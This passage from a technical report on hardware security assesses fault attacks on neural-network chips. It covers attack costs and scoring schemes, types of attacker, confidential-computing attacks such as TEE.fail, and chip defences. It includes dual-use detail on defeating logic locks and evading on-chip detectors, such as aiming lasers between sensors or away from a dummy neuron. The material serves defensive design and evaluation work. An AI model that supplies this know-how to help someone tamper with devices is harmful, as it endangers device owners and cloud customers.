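The layout accounts for nearly the whole cost of attacking a single target, but adds only 2% to the cost per device when there are 10,000 targets. The cost per device never falls below €1,000, because someone still has to reach each device and disturb it. A laser attack on 10,000 targets would require getting hold of every device and opening its package, so an attacker who needs a laser is unlikely to have enough targets to benefit fully from sharing the layout. Attacks that use an electromagnetic pulse could spread more easily, because the pulse works through an ordinary plastic package.

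An attacker can also find a spot to target by trial on one copy of the chip, and the same spot may work on other copies. If it does, the layout replaces only that one search. In the example, the search is cheaper for any number of targets because each later attack costs the same either way. A recovered layout would pay off only if it made later attacks cheaper or let the attacker do something the search could not. If it saved €100 per attack, the attacker would need more than 1,800 targets to make up the extra €180,000.

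There is little evidence that such a spot transfers, since Wu and colleagues compared only two microcontrollers, but Hommes and colleagues assume that it does. A recovered layout gives the same coordinates for every copy of the chip, but the attacker may still have to adjust the laser's strength from one copy to the next.

### How evaluators score an attack

Laboratories that certify smart cards already score finding an attack ("identification") separately from repeating it on a different device ("exploitation"), then add the two scores. They work under the Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating product security, and follow the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024). GlobalPlatform (2026), a standards organisation for secure chips, notes that the general Common Criteria method combines the two phases instead.

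The points depend on the time, expertise, knowledge of the design, number of samples and equipment that the attacker needs. A sixth factor covers special test samples from the manufacturer. A higher total means a harder attack:

- 0 to 15 points: the product gets no rating.
- 16 to 20: it resists attackers with basic potential.
- 21 to 24: enhanced-basic potential.
- 25 to 30: moderate potential.
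- 31 or more: high potential.

The first phase is supposed to produce a script of step-by-step instructions, and the method assumes that a different attacker then follows it. For a fault attack, the script gives the position and timing of the fault. The second attacker therefore doesn't have to search the chip or recover its layout.

The next table applies the method to four attacks on an imaginary chip. The point values come from the Joint Interpretation Library, but the level assigned to each attack is only illustrative.

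| Phase and factor | Laser, layout recovered from a spare | Laser, spot found by trial | Laser, layout taken from the designer | Voltage glitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding: time | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Finding: expertise | 7 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Finding: knowledge of the design | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Finding: equipment | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Repeating: time | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Repeating: expertise | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
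| Repeating: equipment | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| **Total** | **26** | **20** | **25** | **9** |

The first attack takes more than a month to prepare and needs experts in both reverse engineering and fault injection. It also needs a reverse-engineering workstation, which the method classes as "bespoke" equipment, typically costing over €200,000. A laser workstation falls into the cheaper "specialised" category. The first attack therefore scores six points more than the search by trial, all for finding the attack, which is enough to move the chip from basic to moderate resistance. Once a script exists, the three laser attacks are equally hard to repeat, at nine points each.

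The sacrificed chip adds nothing to the score, because an attack that uses fewer than ten samples gets no points for them. This is reasonable for a mass-produced microcontroller but less so for a rare chip. An attack counts as impractical if finding it would use up too many samples, and the limit depends on how many chips the manufacturer makes. The formula gives a limit of 1,025 samples for a product with 20,000 copies and 12 for a research prototype with 50, though an attacker might struggle to get even one spare prototype.

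Evaluators judge a product by the attack that takes the least effort. If a voltage glitch achieves the attacker's aim, the 26 points for the aimed laser attack don't make the chip safer. The need for a layout raises the score only when every attack that serves the same purpose needs one. An attacker who wants to force a chosen answer might need a layout, but one who only wants to ruin the network's accuracy usually doesn't.

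The assumption that attackers share their scripts is deliberately pessimistic. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), the version of the method from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, notes that rival criminal groups might keep a profitable attack to themselves. Each group would then have to pay the one-off cost itself, and the formula would include only the targets that group could reach. Academic researchers do publish their methods, though not always the exact coordinates.

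The method makes an exception that would also apply to chips with a neural network in their wiring. If every smart card contains the same master key and an attacker reads it from one card's memory, repeating the attack gets no points, because the script already contains the key. The weights in a mask ROM are also the same in every copy. Someone who extracted a private model from one such chip would not need access to any other, so the fact that an end user can reach only a few devices does not protect against this kind of theft.

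### A score for reverse engineering

CRESS, the 2026 scoring system by Hepp and colleagues, rates attacks that involve reverse engineering from 0 to 10, with higher scores for more severe threats. One part of the score covers how easily someone could carry out the attack, and the other covers the harm. The table shows how the first part's five main attributes apply to the AES attack in which a map of one chip's flip-flops guided a laser on another. Values close to 1 indicate a more severe attack, and the weight controls how much each attribute counts.

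| Attribute | Rating of the laser attack | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | End user | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reverse-engineering result needed | Recognised standard cells | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Public information about the design | None | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Difficulty of the attack itself | High, needs a specialised laboratory | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Interference with the supply chain | None | 0.93 | 0.69 |

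CRESS combines the five values for ease in a weighted geometric mean, then lowers their contribution if a countermeasure exists. The harm score covers the secrecy and integrity of the chip's design, and the secrecy, integrity and availability of what is on the device. The laser attack's main harms are the loss of the AES key and of information about the design. The attack scores 4.42 out of 10 overall, with 6.6 for ease and 5.3 for harm.

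Hepp and colleagues derived most of the values and weights from 21 interviews with experts, who placed each option on a scale from "not critical" to "critical". The experts included the five members of the team. The team discarded two interviews and parts of two others because of misunderstandings, leaving 19 for most questions. This is a small sample, although few people specialise in the subject.

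The experts disagreed about how dangerous an end user is. Most rated end users highly critical because malicious users are probably more common than, say, malicious chip designers. Others gave a low rating because an end user can affect only one or a few products, while a designer can compromise a whole batch. The end user's average rating of 0.74 is the highest for any type of attacker, ahead of 0.69 for a foundry, the factory that makes the chips.

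One side seems to have judged how likely an attack is, and the other how far it reaches. CRESS has no separate attribute for the number of devices within reach, so a single value has to cover both. It also doesn't record whether the attacker can pass a map on to others. An end user who publishes a map increases the attack's reach, but everyone who uses it still needs a device to attack.

Putting the published values into the published formula gives about 4.8, not 4.42, so differences of a few tenths mean little. The formula is more useful for testing how much the need for reverse engineering affects the score. The laser attack would score about 5.9 if a photograph of the die were enough and about 4.3 if the attacker needed a complete netlist, a difference of 1.6 points out of 10. Even if the attacker needed to know what every circuit does, the score would fall only to about 3.8, because the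 harm would stay the same and CRESS gives harm more weight than ease.

Under both CRESS and the smart-card method, needing to know the layout is therefore a moderate obstacle. Neither method has been calibrated on neural networks, and the harm in the CRESS example is the theft of a cipher key. A few wrong answers from a digit reader would be less serious than that, but the loss of a valuable model could be worse.

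### Four attackers

The table compares what four kinds of attacker would start with.

| Attacker | Source of the layout | Time with the target | Devices within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device owner | A spare, taken apart | Unlimited | Usually a few |
| Thief with brief access | Someone else's map, or a spare studied beforehand | Minutes, unless they keep the device | One at a time |
| Insider or foundry | Often their own workplace | Depends on the job | Up to every copy of the chip |
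| State laboratory | Any of these sources | Unlimited once it has the device | Few, chosen for their value |

**The device owner** has the best conditions for a laser attack but often the least reason to carry one out. Someone who owns a digit reader gains little by making it misread digits. The exceptions are devices that restrict or monitor the person who has them, such as a meter or an access-control camera. Otherwise, an owner is more likely to want the model itself, and may be willing to open and destroy a few devices to get it.

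A thief can take as long as needed to prepare on a spare device, so the time limit applies only to the final attack. A few minutes might be enough to apply an electromagnetic pulse, but not to remove a chip's package and align a laser. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), a version of the scoring method for larger equipment, includes a factor for this sort of limit, called the "window of opportunity".

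Work on a phone processor shows how different the two phases can be. Ledger's *Is Your Smartphone’s Hardware Safe?* (2025) describes an electromagnetic attack on the MediaTek Dimensity 7300, a 4-nanometre chip. The team started in February 2025 and gained complete control of the processor in early May. Without using a layout, it found where to place the coil by watching how pulses changed the phone's start-up messages. Each later attempt took about a second and succeeded 0.1% to 1% of the time, so success would take about 2 to 17 minutes on average. Ledger sells hardware wallets, which compete with phones as a place to keep cryptocurrency keys, but the experiment is still good evidence that a small manufacturing process doesn't prevent this kind of attack.

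The attack required taking the phone apart, so a thief could not do it unnoticed in a café. A thief who keeps the device has as long as the attack takes. In November, The Hacker News (2026) reported an attack on some AMD and Intel computers in which someone who opens the case can reset the limit on PIN attempts and find the PIN in days. A thief can also steal the model or other data this way, but the owner no longer relies on the missing device's answers, so someone who wants the network to misread images must attack it where it is in use.

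**An insider** may already have the layout but not access to the target. A chip designer knows where the drivers are but may never see a finished product in use, and a repair technician who handles the product doesn't have the layout. The smart-card method gives 6 points for design information that only a few teams can see and 9 for the most tightly held. In the illustrative scores above, taking the layout from the designer (25 points) is therefore almost as hard as recovering it from a chip (26 points). It would be much easier for someone who works with those files.

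A foundry doesn't need access to the finished device if it can alter the chip during manufacture. CRESS scores two hardware Trojans at 4.15 and 4.16, close to the laser attack's 4.42, but for the opposite reason. The Trojans score 7.4 for harm, but only about 4 for ease because the attacker has to understand and change the design.

**A state laboratory** can pay the full one-off cost of attacking a single target. Breier and Hou mention focused X-ray beams that can disturb one transistor while the chip is still in its package. The equipment costs millions of dollars, and they consider such attacks a realistic threat only to very critical systems, such as military communications. A state still needs physical access to the target. If it captures one drone, it can map the chip and perhaps copy the model, but it cannot aim a laser at the chips of the drones still flying. What it learned might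 still help it design adversarial images that fool those drones.

### Edge devices and data centres

Edge devices, such as cameras and cars, run their networks where people use them, often in places that provide little protection. Hommes and colleagues consider physical access a reasonable assumption for such devices. Many are also cheap and easy to buy, so an attacker who needs a spare can get one. But one fault usually affects one device, and a person who can reach a camera can often cover its lens or cut its power instead. A fault attack is therefore worth the effort mainly when the attacker needs the device to appear normal or to produce a particular wrong output.

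In a data centre, one machine may serve thousands of customers, so a successful fault could do more harm, but outsiders rarely get near the hardware. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, list restricted entry, vetted technicians and isolated management networks among the usual precautions, but add that the highest level of trust requires more. A customer who rents a machine may not trust the company that runs it, and that company's staff have all the access a physical attacker needs. Tom's Hardware's *Another AMD Zen 'Secure Encrypted Virtualization' Vulnerability Demonstrated by Researchers* raises the same concern about a voltage attack on AMD processors, which hardly affects ordinary users but could be used by a rogue administrator against a cloud provider's customers.

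Confidential computing is meant to protect customers from such people by isolating and encrypting their data while a processor works on it. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that defeats this protection. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attacker must take over the operating system's kernel and spend about three minutes placing a small piece of hardware between a memory module and its slot. TEE.fail reads data instead of causing faults, but it shows how little time an insider may need. The attacker doesn't need the chip's layout, because memory modules plug into standard slots.

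TEE.fail matters for neural networks because NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on protected Intel or AMD processors. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that the attack also breaks GPU attestation, the check customers use to confirm that a graphics processor is genuine and correctly set up. A customer could therefore send a private model to a machine that only appears to be protected.

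Locked doors also do nothing against Rowhammer, which someone who rents part of a machine may be able to use remotely.

### What chipmakers leave out of scope

Chipmakers often say that physical attacks are outside a product's threat model, meaning that they did not design it to resist them. AMD responded to TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), saying that it planned no mitigation. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. Schneier on Security objects that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves, the protected areas in these processors, are supposed to withstand.

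AMD has taken the same position on fault attacks. Vulners' *Voltage Fault Injection on SEV Virtual Machines* (2025) and *Physical Attacks Leading to Bypass of ASP Boot ROM Secure Boot* (2025) summarise two AMD notices issued on the same day in August. The first concerns voltage faults on an EPYC 7272 server processor, and the second concerns physical attacks on a Ryzen 8600G desktop processor. AMD places both outside the threat model. In *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (February 2026), AMD also excluded an optical attack through the back of its 7-series FPGAs, which could reveal the chip's decrypted configuration. For an accelerator on such an FPGA, that configuration describes the hardware design. AMD advised customers to keep their systems closed and physically secure.

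After Ledger broke the security of its phone processor, MediaTek said that the chip was for consumer products, not for finance or specialised security hardware, and that makers of products such as cryptocurrency wallets should add their own countermeasures. Ledger replied that phones are often lost or stolen, so a phone's threat model cannot reasonably exclude hardware attacks.

These statements set out which attacks a company takes responsibility for, not how difficult the attacks are. MediaTek called electromagnetic attacks out of scope although Ledger's attack took only minutes once the team had prepared it. What counts as out of scope can also differ between products or change over time. AMD rated a voltage attack on the secure start-up of its processors as high severity in *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection*, a notice about a vulnerability with a 2023 identifier. But the 2025 notice about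 the Ryzen 8600G describes a similar attack as outside the threat model.

Some designers do include physical attackers. OpenPRoT, an open project for the component that checks a computer's firmware, puts physical and fault attacks in scope on its *Threat Model* page. The page defines attackers with the smart-card method and allows them expert skills, bespoke equipment and full knowledge of the open-source design, so the project does not rely on the difficulty of reverse engineering for protection.

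## Which defences hold when the attacker knows the layout?

A designer can try to hide where the current drivers are, or can build drivers that keep working when disturbed. Hiding the layout makes an attack harder, but it stops helping once someone has recovered the layout or found a sensitive spot by trial and error. Robust circuits don't depend on secrecy. Researchers have proposed several for spiking networks, but each covers only part of the problem, and they have tested them only in simulation.

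### Kerckhoffs's principle on a chip

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher system should stay secure even if the enemy steals it. Only the key has to be secret, and users can replace it if it leaks. *Increased security through open source* (2008) raises the question of whether this principle covers only a system's design or also its implementation. A chip's layout is part of the implementation. But a laboratory with a spare chip can recover the layout, so a cautious designer has to assume that attackers have it.

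This doesn't oblige anyone to publish a layout. *New Family of Stream Ciphers as Physically Clone-Resistant VLSI-Structures* (2019) notes that designers need only treat the method as public while they create it. A company can keep its layout secret as long as the chip would be safe without that secrecy. Some projects do publish, such as OpenTitan, an open-source security chip that *The Unpatchable Silicon* (2021) gives as an example of Kerckhoffs's approach. But according to *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), relying on obfuscation to secure hardware is still common.

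The principle is a good test of a chip, but a key gives little protection against fault attacks. A laser frees charge in a transistor, and a key doesn't change how the transistor responds to light. The location of a driver can't serve as the key either, because every copy of the chip has the same layout and the manufacturer can't change it after a leak.

A secret key can still protect data when the attacker knows the layout. *Threshold-based Obfuscated Keys with Quantifiable Security against Invasive Readout* (2017) proposes hiding only a key, in the electrical properties of certain transistors, and letting the attacker know the rest of the design. A chip could encrypt its weights with such a key, which would make the model harder to steal but would not protect the drivers from a laser.

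Random differences between chips come closer to acting as a secret key against fault attacks. In the stream-cipher proposal, every chip gets its own randomly chosen functions, so an attacker has to repeat the whole attack on each chip. Spiking chips that learn after manufacture may have a similar advantage by accident, because the neuron for the digit 7 could be in a different place on each chip. An attacker who found it by trial and error would have to search again on every device.

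### Camouflaged cells

Camouflaging makes gates with different functions look the same. *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu, 2019), a survey of ways to hide a design, describes a cell that can be a NAND, NOR or XOR gate. Some electrical contacts in such cells are real and others are dummies, and a photograph doesn't show which are which.

If a chip has 256 camouflaged cells, each of which could be any of three gates, there are 3²⁵⁶, or about 10¹²², possible circuits. SAT solvers have still worked out designs with up to 256 camouflaged gates, because every comparison with a working chip rules out many possibilities at once. Camouflaging more gates would make this harder, but a three-way cell takes four times the area of an ordinary NAND gate and uses 5.5 times the power, so designers camouflage only some of the gates.

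Newer "covert gates" contain transistors that are always on or always off. The difference is in the doping, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties, and an ordinary electron-microscope image doesn't show it. *Scalable IP Mimicry* (2025) states that no published work has reverse engineered covert gates, although its own scheme uses them. Knechtel and colleagues warned in 2019 that an electron microscope might eventually reveal a related type of doped cell by showing differences in voltage.

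Camouflage hides a cell's function, but an attacker with a laser mainly needs to know its location. Hepp and colleagues suggest camouflage as a defence against the AES attack, in which the attackers used a map of flip-flops to aim the laser. They recognised flip-flops by their many transistors, so the camouflage would have to make other cells look equally large. A spiking chip's drivers would be harder to disguise, because an attacker could recognise them by their position at the edge of a crossbar.

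### Logic locking

Logic locking adds gates to a circuit so that it works correctly only with a secret key, which the chip's owner loads after manufacture. The simplest lock is an XOR gate on a wire, which passes the signal unchanged if its key bit is 0 and inverts it if the bit is 1. An attacker can see every gate in the layout but not the key, so in theory locking satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle.

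Attackers have broken most locking schemes. Karn, Mankali and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logic Encryption*, explain that early locks revealed the key because an XOR gate meant a key bit of 0 and its opposite, an XNOR gate, meant a 1. In 2015, a SAT attack defeated every scheme then known. Designers responded with locks that let each test rule out only one wrong key, so finding a 64-bit key could take up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 tests (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹).

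These locks reveal so little in each test only because a wrong key produces wrong outputs for very few inputs. This is a drawback especially for neural networks, because someone who copied a locked accelerator could load a wrong key and still have a network that almost always worked.

Attackers can also remove part of the lock. Aksoy, Munir and Akleylek (2026), in *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography*, did this to an earlier scheme in which an AES circuit controls the locking gates. They found the edge of the AES circuit by looking for places where signals that depend only on the key meet signals that depend on the chip's ordinary inputs. They then deleted that circuit and used a SAT solver to find the values it had been supplying, so they didn't have to break AES.

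One scheme uses a simpler cipher and disguises its connections to the rest of the chip. It resisted the attacks its designers considered. On a large test circuit, two earlier cipher-based schemes produced designs up to 11.6 and 59.8 times as large.

*Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) points out that a strong lock can still fail if the key leaks while the chip is running. Sorrentino and colleagues report that the CiMSAT attack on locks for in-memory computing chips defeated 90% of the 176 configurations tested, within 1,000 seconds each.

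Locking does even less against fault attacks, because anyone who buys a working device gets a chip that is already unlocked and can inject faults without the key. The lock also may not hide what each circuit block does. Karn and colleagues describe a neural network, GNN-RE, that can identify these functions in a locked design.

### Split manufacturing

Split manufacturing hides part of a chip's wiring from the advanced foundry that makes its transistors and lowest wires. A second, trusted foundry adds the upper layers. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) reports that test chips made this way had almost no defects and ran about 5% slower.

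The first foundry can try to guess the missing connections, because design software tends to place connected gates close together. On circuits of up to about 3,500 gates, an attack based on distance recovered an average of 96% of the hidden connections. On a circuit with 847,000 gates, the best of several such attacks recovered about 5%. SAT attacks did better on a circuit of 94,249 gates, recovering a design with the same function. Knechtel and colleagues describe one such attack that assumes the attacker has a working chip, which usually doesn't exist when a design is first manufactured.

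The missing wires could make it harder for a foundry to decide where to put a hardware Trojan. The foundry can still see the transistors, so it could look for rows of drivers beside an array. Someone who buys the finished chip has the wires too, and can take the whole chip apart.

| Defence | What it hides | From whom | What a buyer who opens the chip can still find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflaged cells | What some gates do | Buyers | Where every cell is |
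| Logic locking | The key | Foundries and buyers | The whole layout |
| Split manufacturing | The upper wiring | The foundry that makes the transistors | The whole layout |

CRESS, the scoring system by Hepp and colleagues, does not distinguish between hiding a circuit and making it robust. The experts they interviewed rated different types of countermeasure about equally, so any effective countermeasure lowers the ease-of-attack part of the score by the same 37%. This equal weighting makes sense if the attacker has not yet recovered the layout, but not if they already have it.

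### Circuits that resist a change in supply voltage

Nagarajan and colleagues propose several circuits for spiking chips that would work even if the attacker knew where they were. The first is a more robust current driver. In the original driver, the current depends on the supply voltage. The new one uses an amplifier to hold the voltage across a resistor at a fixed reference, so the current is

I = Vref / R.

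The supply voltage no longer appears in the formula, so changing it should not alter the pulses, as long as the amplifier still has enough voltage to work. The new driver uses 3% more power and adds almost no area, because the neurons' capacitors occupy most of the chip.

The other circuits stabilise the neuron's threshold. One gets the threshold from a bandgap reference, a circuit designed to give the same voltage when the supply or temperature changes. Nagarajan and colleagues cite another team's 2007 design, whose output varies by ±0.56%, and conclude that the network would lose almost no accuracy. But that figure covers supplies from 0.85 to 1 V, and the simulated attacks ranged from 0.8 to 1.2 V.

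The reference takes up as much area as 130 neurons, which increases the area of the 200-neuron design by 65%. If one reference could serve 20,000 neurons, the increase would be 0.65%. But sharing it would create a new target, because an attacker who found the reference with a laser might shift every threshold at once.

The simpler neuron, the Axon Hillock circuit, has no separate threshold voltage to stabilise. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest two changes to it:

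- **A larger transistor** in the first inverter cuts the reported accuracy loss at 0.8 V from 85.65% to 3.49%, for 25% more power. At 1.2 V, it makes the threshold's shift slightly worse.
- **A comparator** replaces that inverter and compares the membrane with a fixed voltage, for 11% more power. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the extra area as negligible, but the comparator also needs a bandgap reference, and they don't seem to have included its area.

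Fixing only the driver or only the threshold could make matters worse. When the whole chip's supply changes, the effects on driver current and threshold partly cancel in an unprotected neuron, and fixing one removes that cancellation. The table gives the number of pulses an Axon Hillock neuron needs to fire, calculated from the published currents and thresholds and ignoring leakage.

| Protection | Supply at 0.8 V | Supply at 1 V | Supply at 1.2 V |
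|---|---|---|---|
| None | 121 | 100 | 88 |
| Constant driver only | 82 | 100 | 117 |
| Fixed threshold only | 147 | 100 | 76 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A fixed threshold alone more than doubles the delay at 0.8 V. A constant driver alone helps little at 0.8 V and increases the error at 1.2 V. A chip with a single supply therefore needs both.

All these results come from simulation, and the improvement from 85.65% to 3.49% is as uncertain as the 85.65% figure. A steady power supply also would not stop a real laser from freeing charge inside the driver or the comparator.

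In the journal version, Nagarajan and colleagues also tried to make the network more robust by changing its training settings and number of neurons. They report recovering 30% to 47% of the lost accuracy, but only for two attacks that had lowered accuracy by 1.9% and 2.7%, so the gain is less than one percentage point. Adding too many neurons did harm, and with 400 per layer the average accuracy under attack fell by 17.18%.

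### A dummy neuron as an alarm

Nagarajan and colleagues also propose a detector. Each layer gets a dummy neuron that takes no part in recognising digits and receives a constant train of pulses. Normally, it should fire the same number of times in every 100-millisecond period. If the count changes by 10% or more, the chip raises an alarm. The detector increases area and power use by about 1% each.

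According to the conference paper, the detector works only against local voltage changes. It would therefore detect the white-box attacks but miss the black-box one. But according to the journal version, the proposed circuits, apparently including the detector, defend against all the attacks.

Neither version explains the limitation. Part of the reason may be the same cancellation between weaker pulses and a lower threshold. By the calculation used for the table, a 10% drop in supply voltage across the whole chip would change the dummy's spike count by only about 8%, too little to trigger the alarm. But a 20% drop would change it by 17%, which is enough, so there is probably another reason. The circuits that count the spikes may also become unreliable when their supply changes.

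The detector could also miss a brief local attack. If an attacker lowers the dummy's threshold by 18%, the dummy fires about 22% more often. The disturbance then has to last about 46 of the 100 milliseconds to raise the count by 10%, and a single laser pulse is far shorter.

A layer of 100 neurons has only one dummy, so an attacker who knows the layout can aim a laser at the other end of the layer, where it might not affect the dummy. Spreading ten dummies through the layer would make them harder to avoid, but would raise the overhead to about 10%.

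### Redundant neurons and checksums

Redundancy lets a network keep working when some of its parts fail. As Sorrentino and colleagues summarise it, *Neuron Fault Tolerance in Spiking Neural Networks*, by Spyrou, El-Sayed and colleagues, combines several methods. Training switches off random neurons so that the network learns not to depend on any one. In the hidden layers, the chip detects the remaining faults and recovers from them. The output layer has three copies of each neuron and uses the majority result.

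Taking a majority vote among three copies of each output neuron protects against one that never stops firing, because the other two outvote it. The output layers contain 0.57% and 0.04% of the neurons in the two networks tested, so tripling them increases the total by only about 1.1% and 0.08%. Sorrentino and colleagues consider neuron-level fault tolerance one of the defences closest to practical use, but the area, power and delay of a complete version are still uncertain.

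When a chip runs three copies of a circuit and takes a majority vote, an attacker who knows the layout has to disturb two of the copies or the circuit that counts the votes. One laser spot might cover two copies if they are side by side, so the designer should place them far apart. Distance doesn't help against a change in the whole chip's supply voltage, which affects all three copies the same way and could make them agree on the wrong answer.

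A memristor crossbar can use checksums instead of copies. In the usual method, an extra column stores the sum of the weights in each row, so its output should equal the sum of the other columns' outputs. If someone disturbs a memristor, the two no longer match. Sorrentino and colleagues describe a design with two checksum blocks that recovered more than 90% of the model's accuracy and added a moderate delay. To evade such a check, an attacker would have to disturb a weight and its checksum by matching amounts, which is much harder than locating them in the layout.

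### Sensors on the chip

Sensors detect the disturbance instead of its effect on the network. A typical voltage sensor sends a signal through a chain of gates during each clock cycle. If the supply drops, the gates slow down and the signal doesn't get as far, so the chip can stop before it uses a faulty result. Knowing where the sensor is doesn't help an attacker who changes the whole chip's supply, because the change reaches the sensor too. This sensor could detect the attack that the dummy neuron misses.

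Local attacks require more sensors. A 3 by 3 millimetre chip might need about nine sensors, one per square millimetre, to detect pulses from a 1-millimetre coil. A laser spot can be a thousand times narrower. Placing light sensors every 50 micrometres would take about 3,600 of them on the same chip, and an attacker with the layout could still aim between them. To stop that attacker, the designer would have to put sensors close to the most valuable targets, such as the drivers and the output neurons.

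The designer also has to decide what the chip should do after an alarm. Shutting down protects a secret key, but an attacker may want a camera or a car to shut down. Repeating the calculation would be safer after a brief fault, though it wouldn't help if the fault had changed the stored weights.
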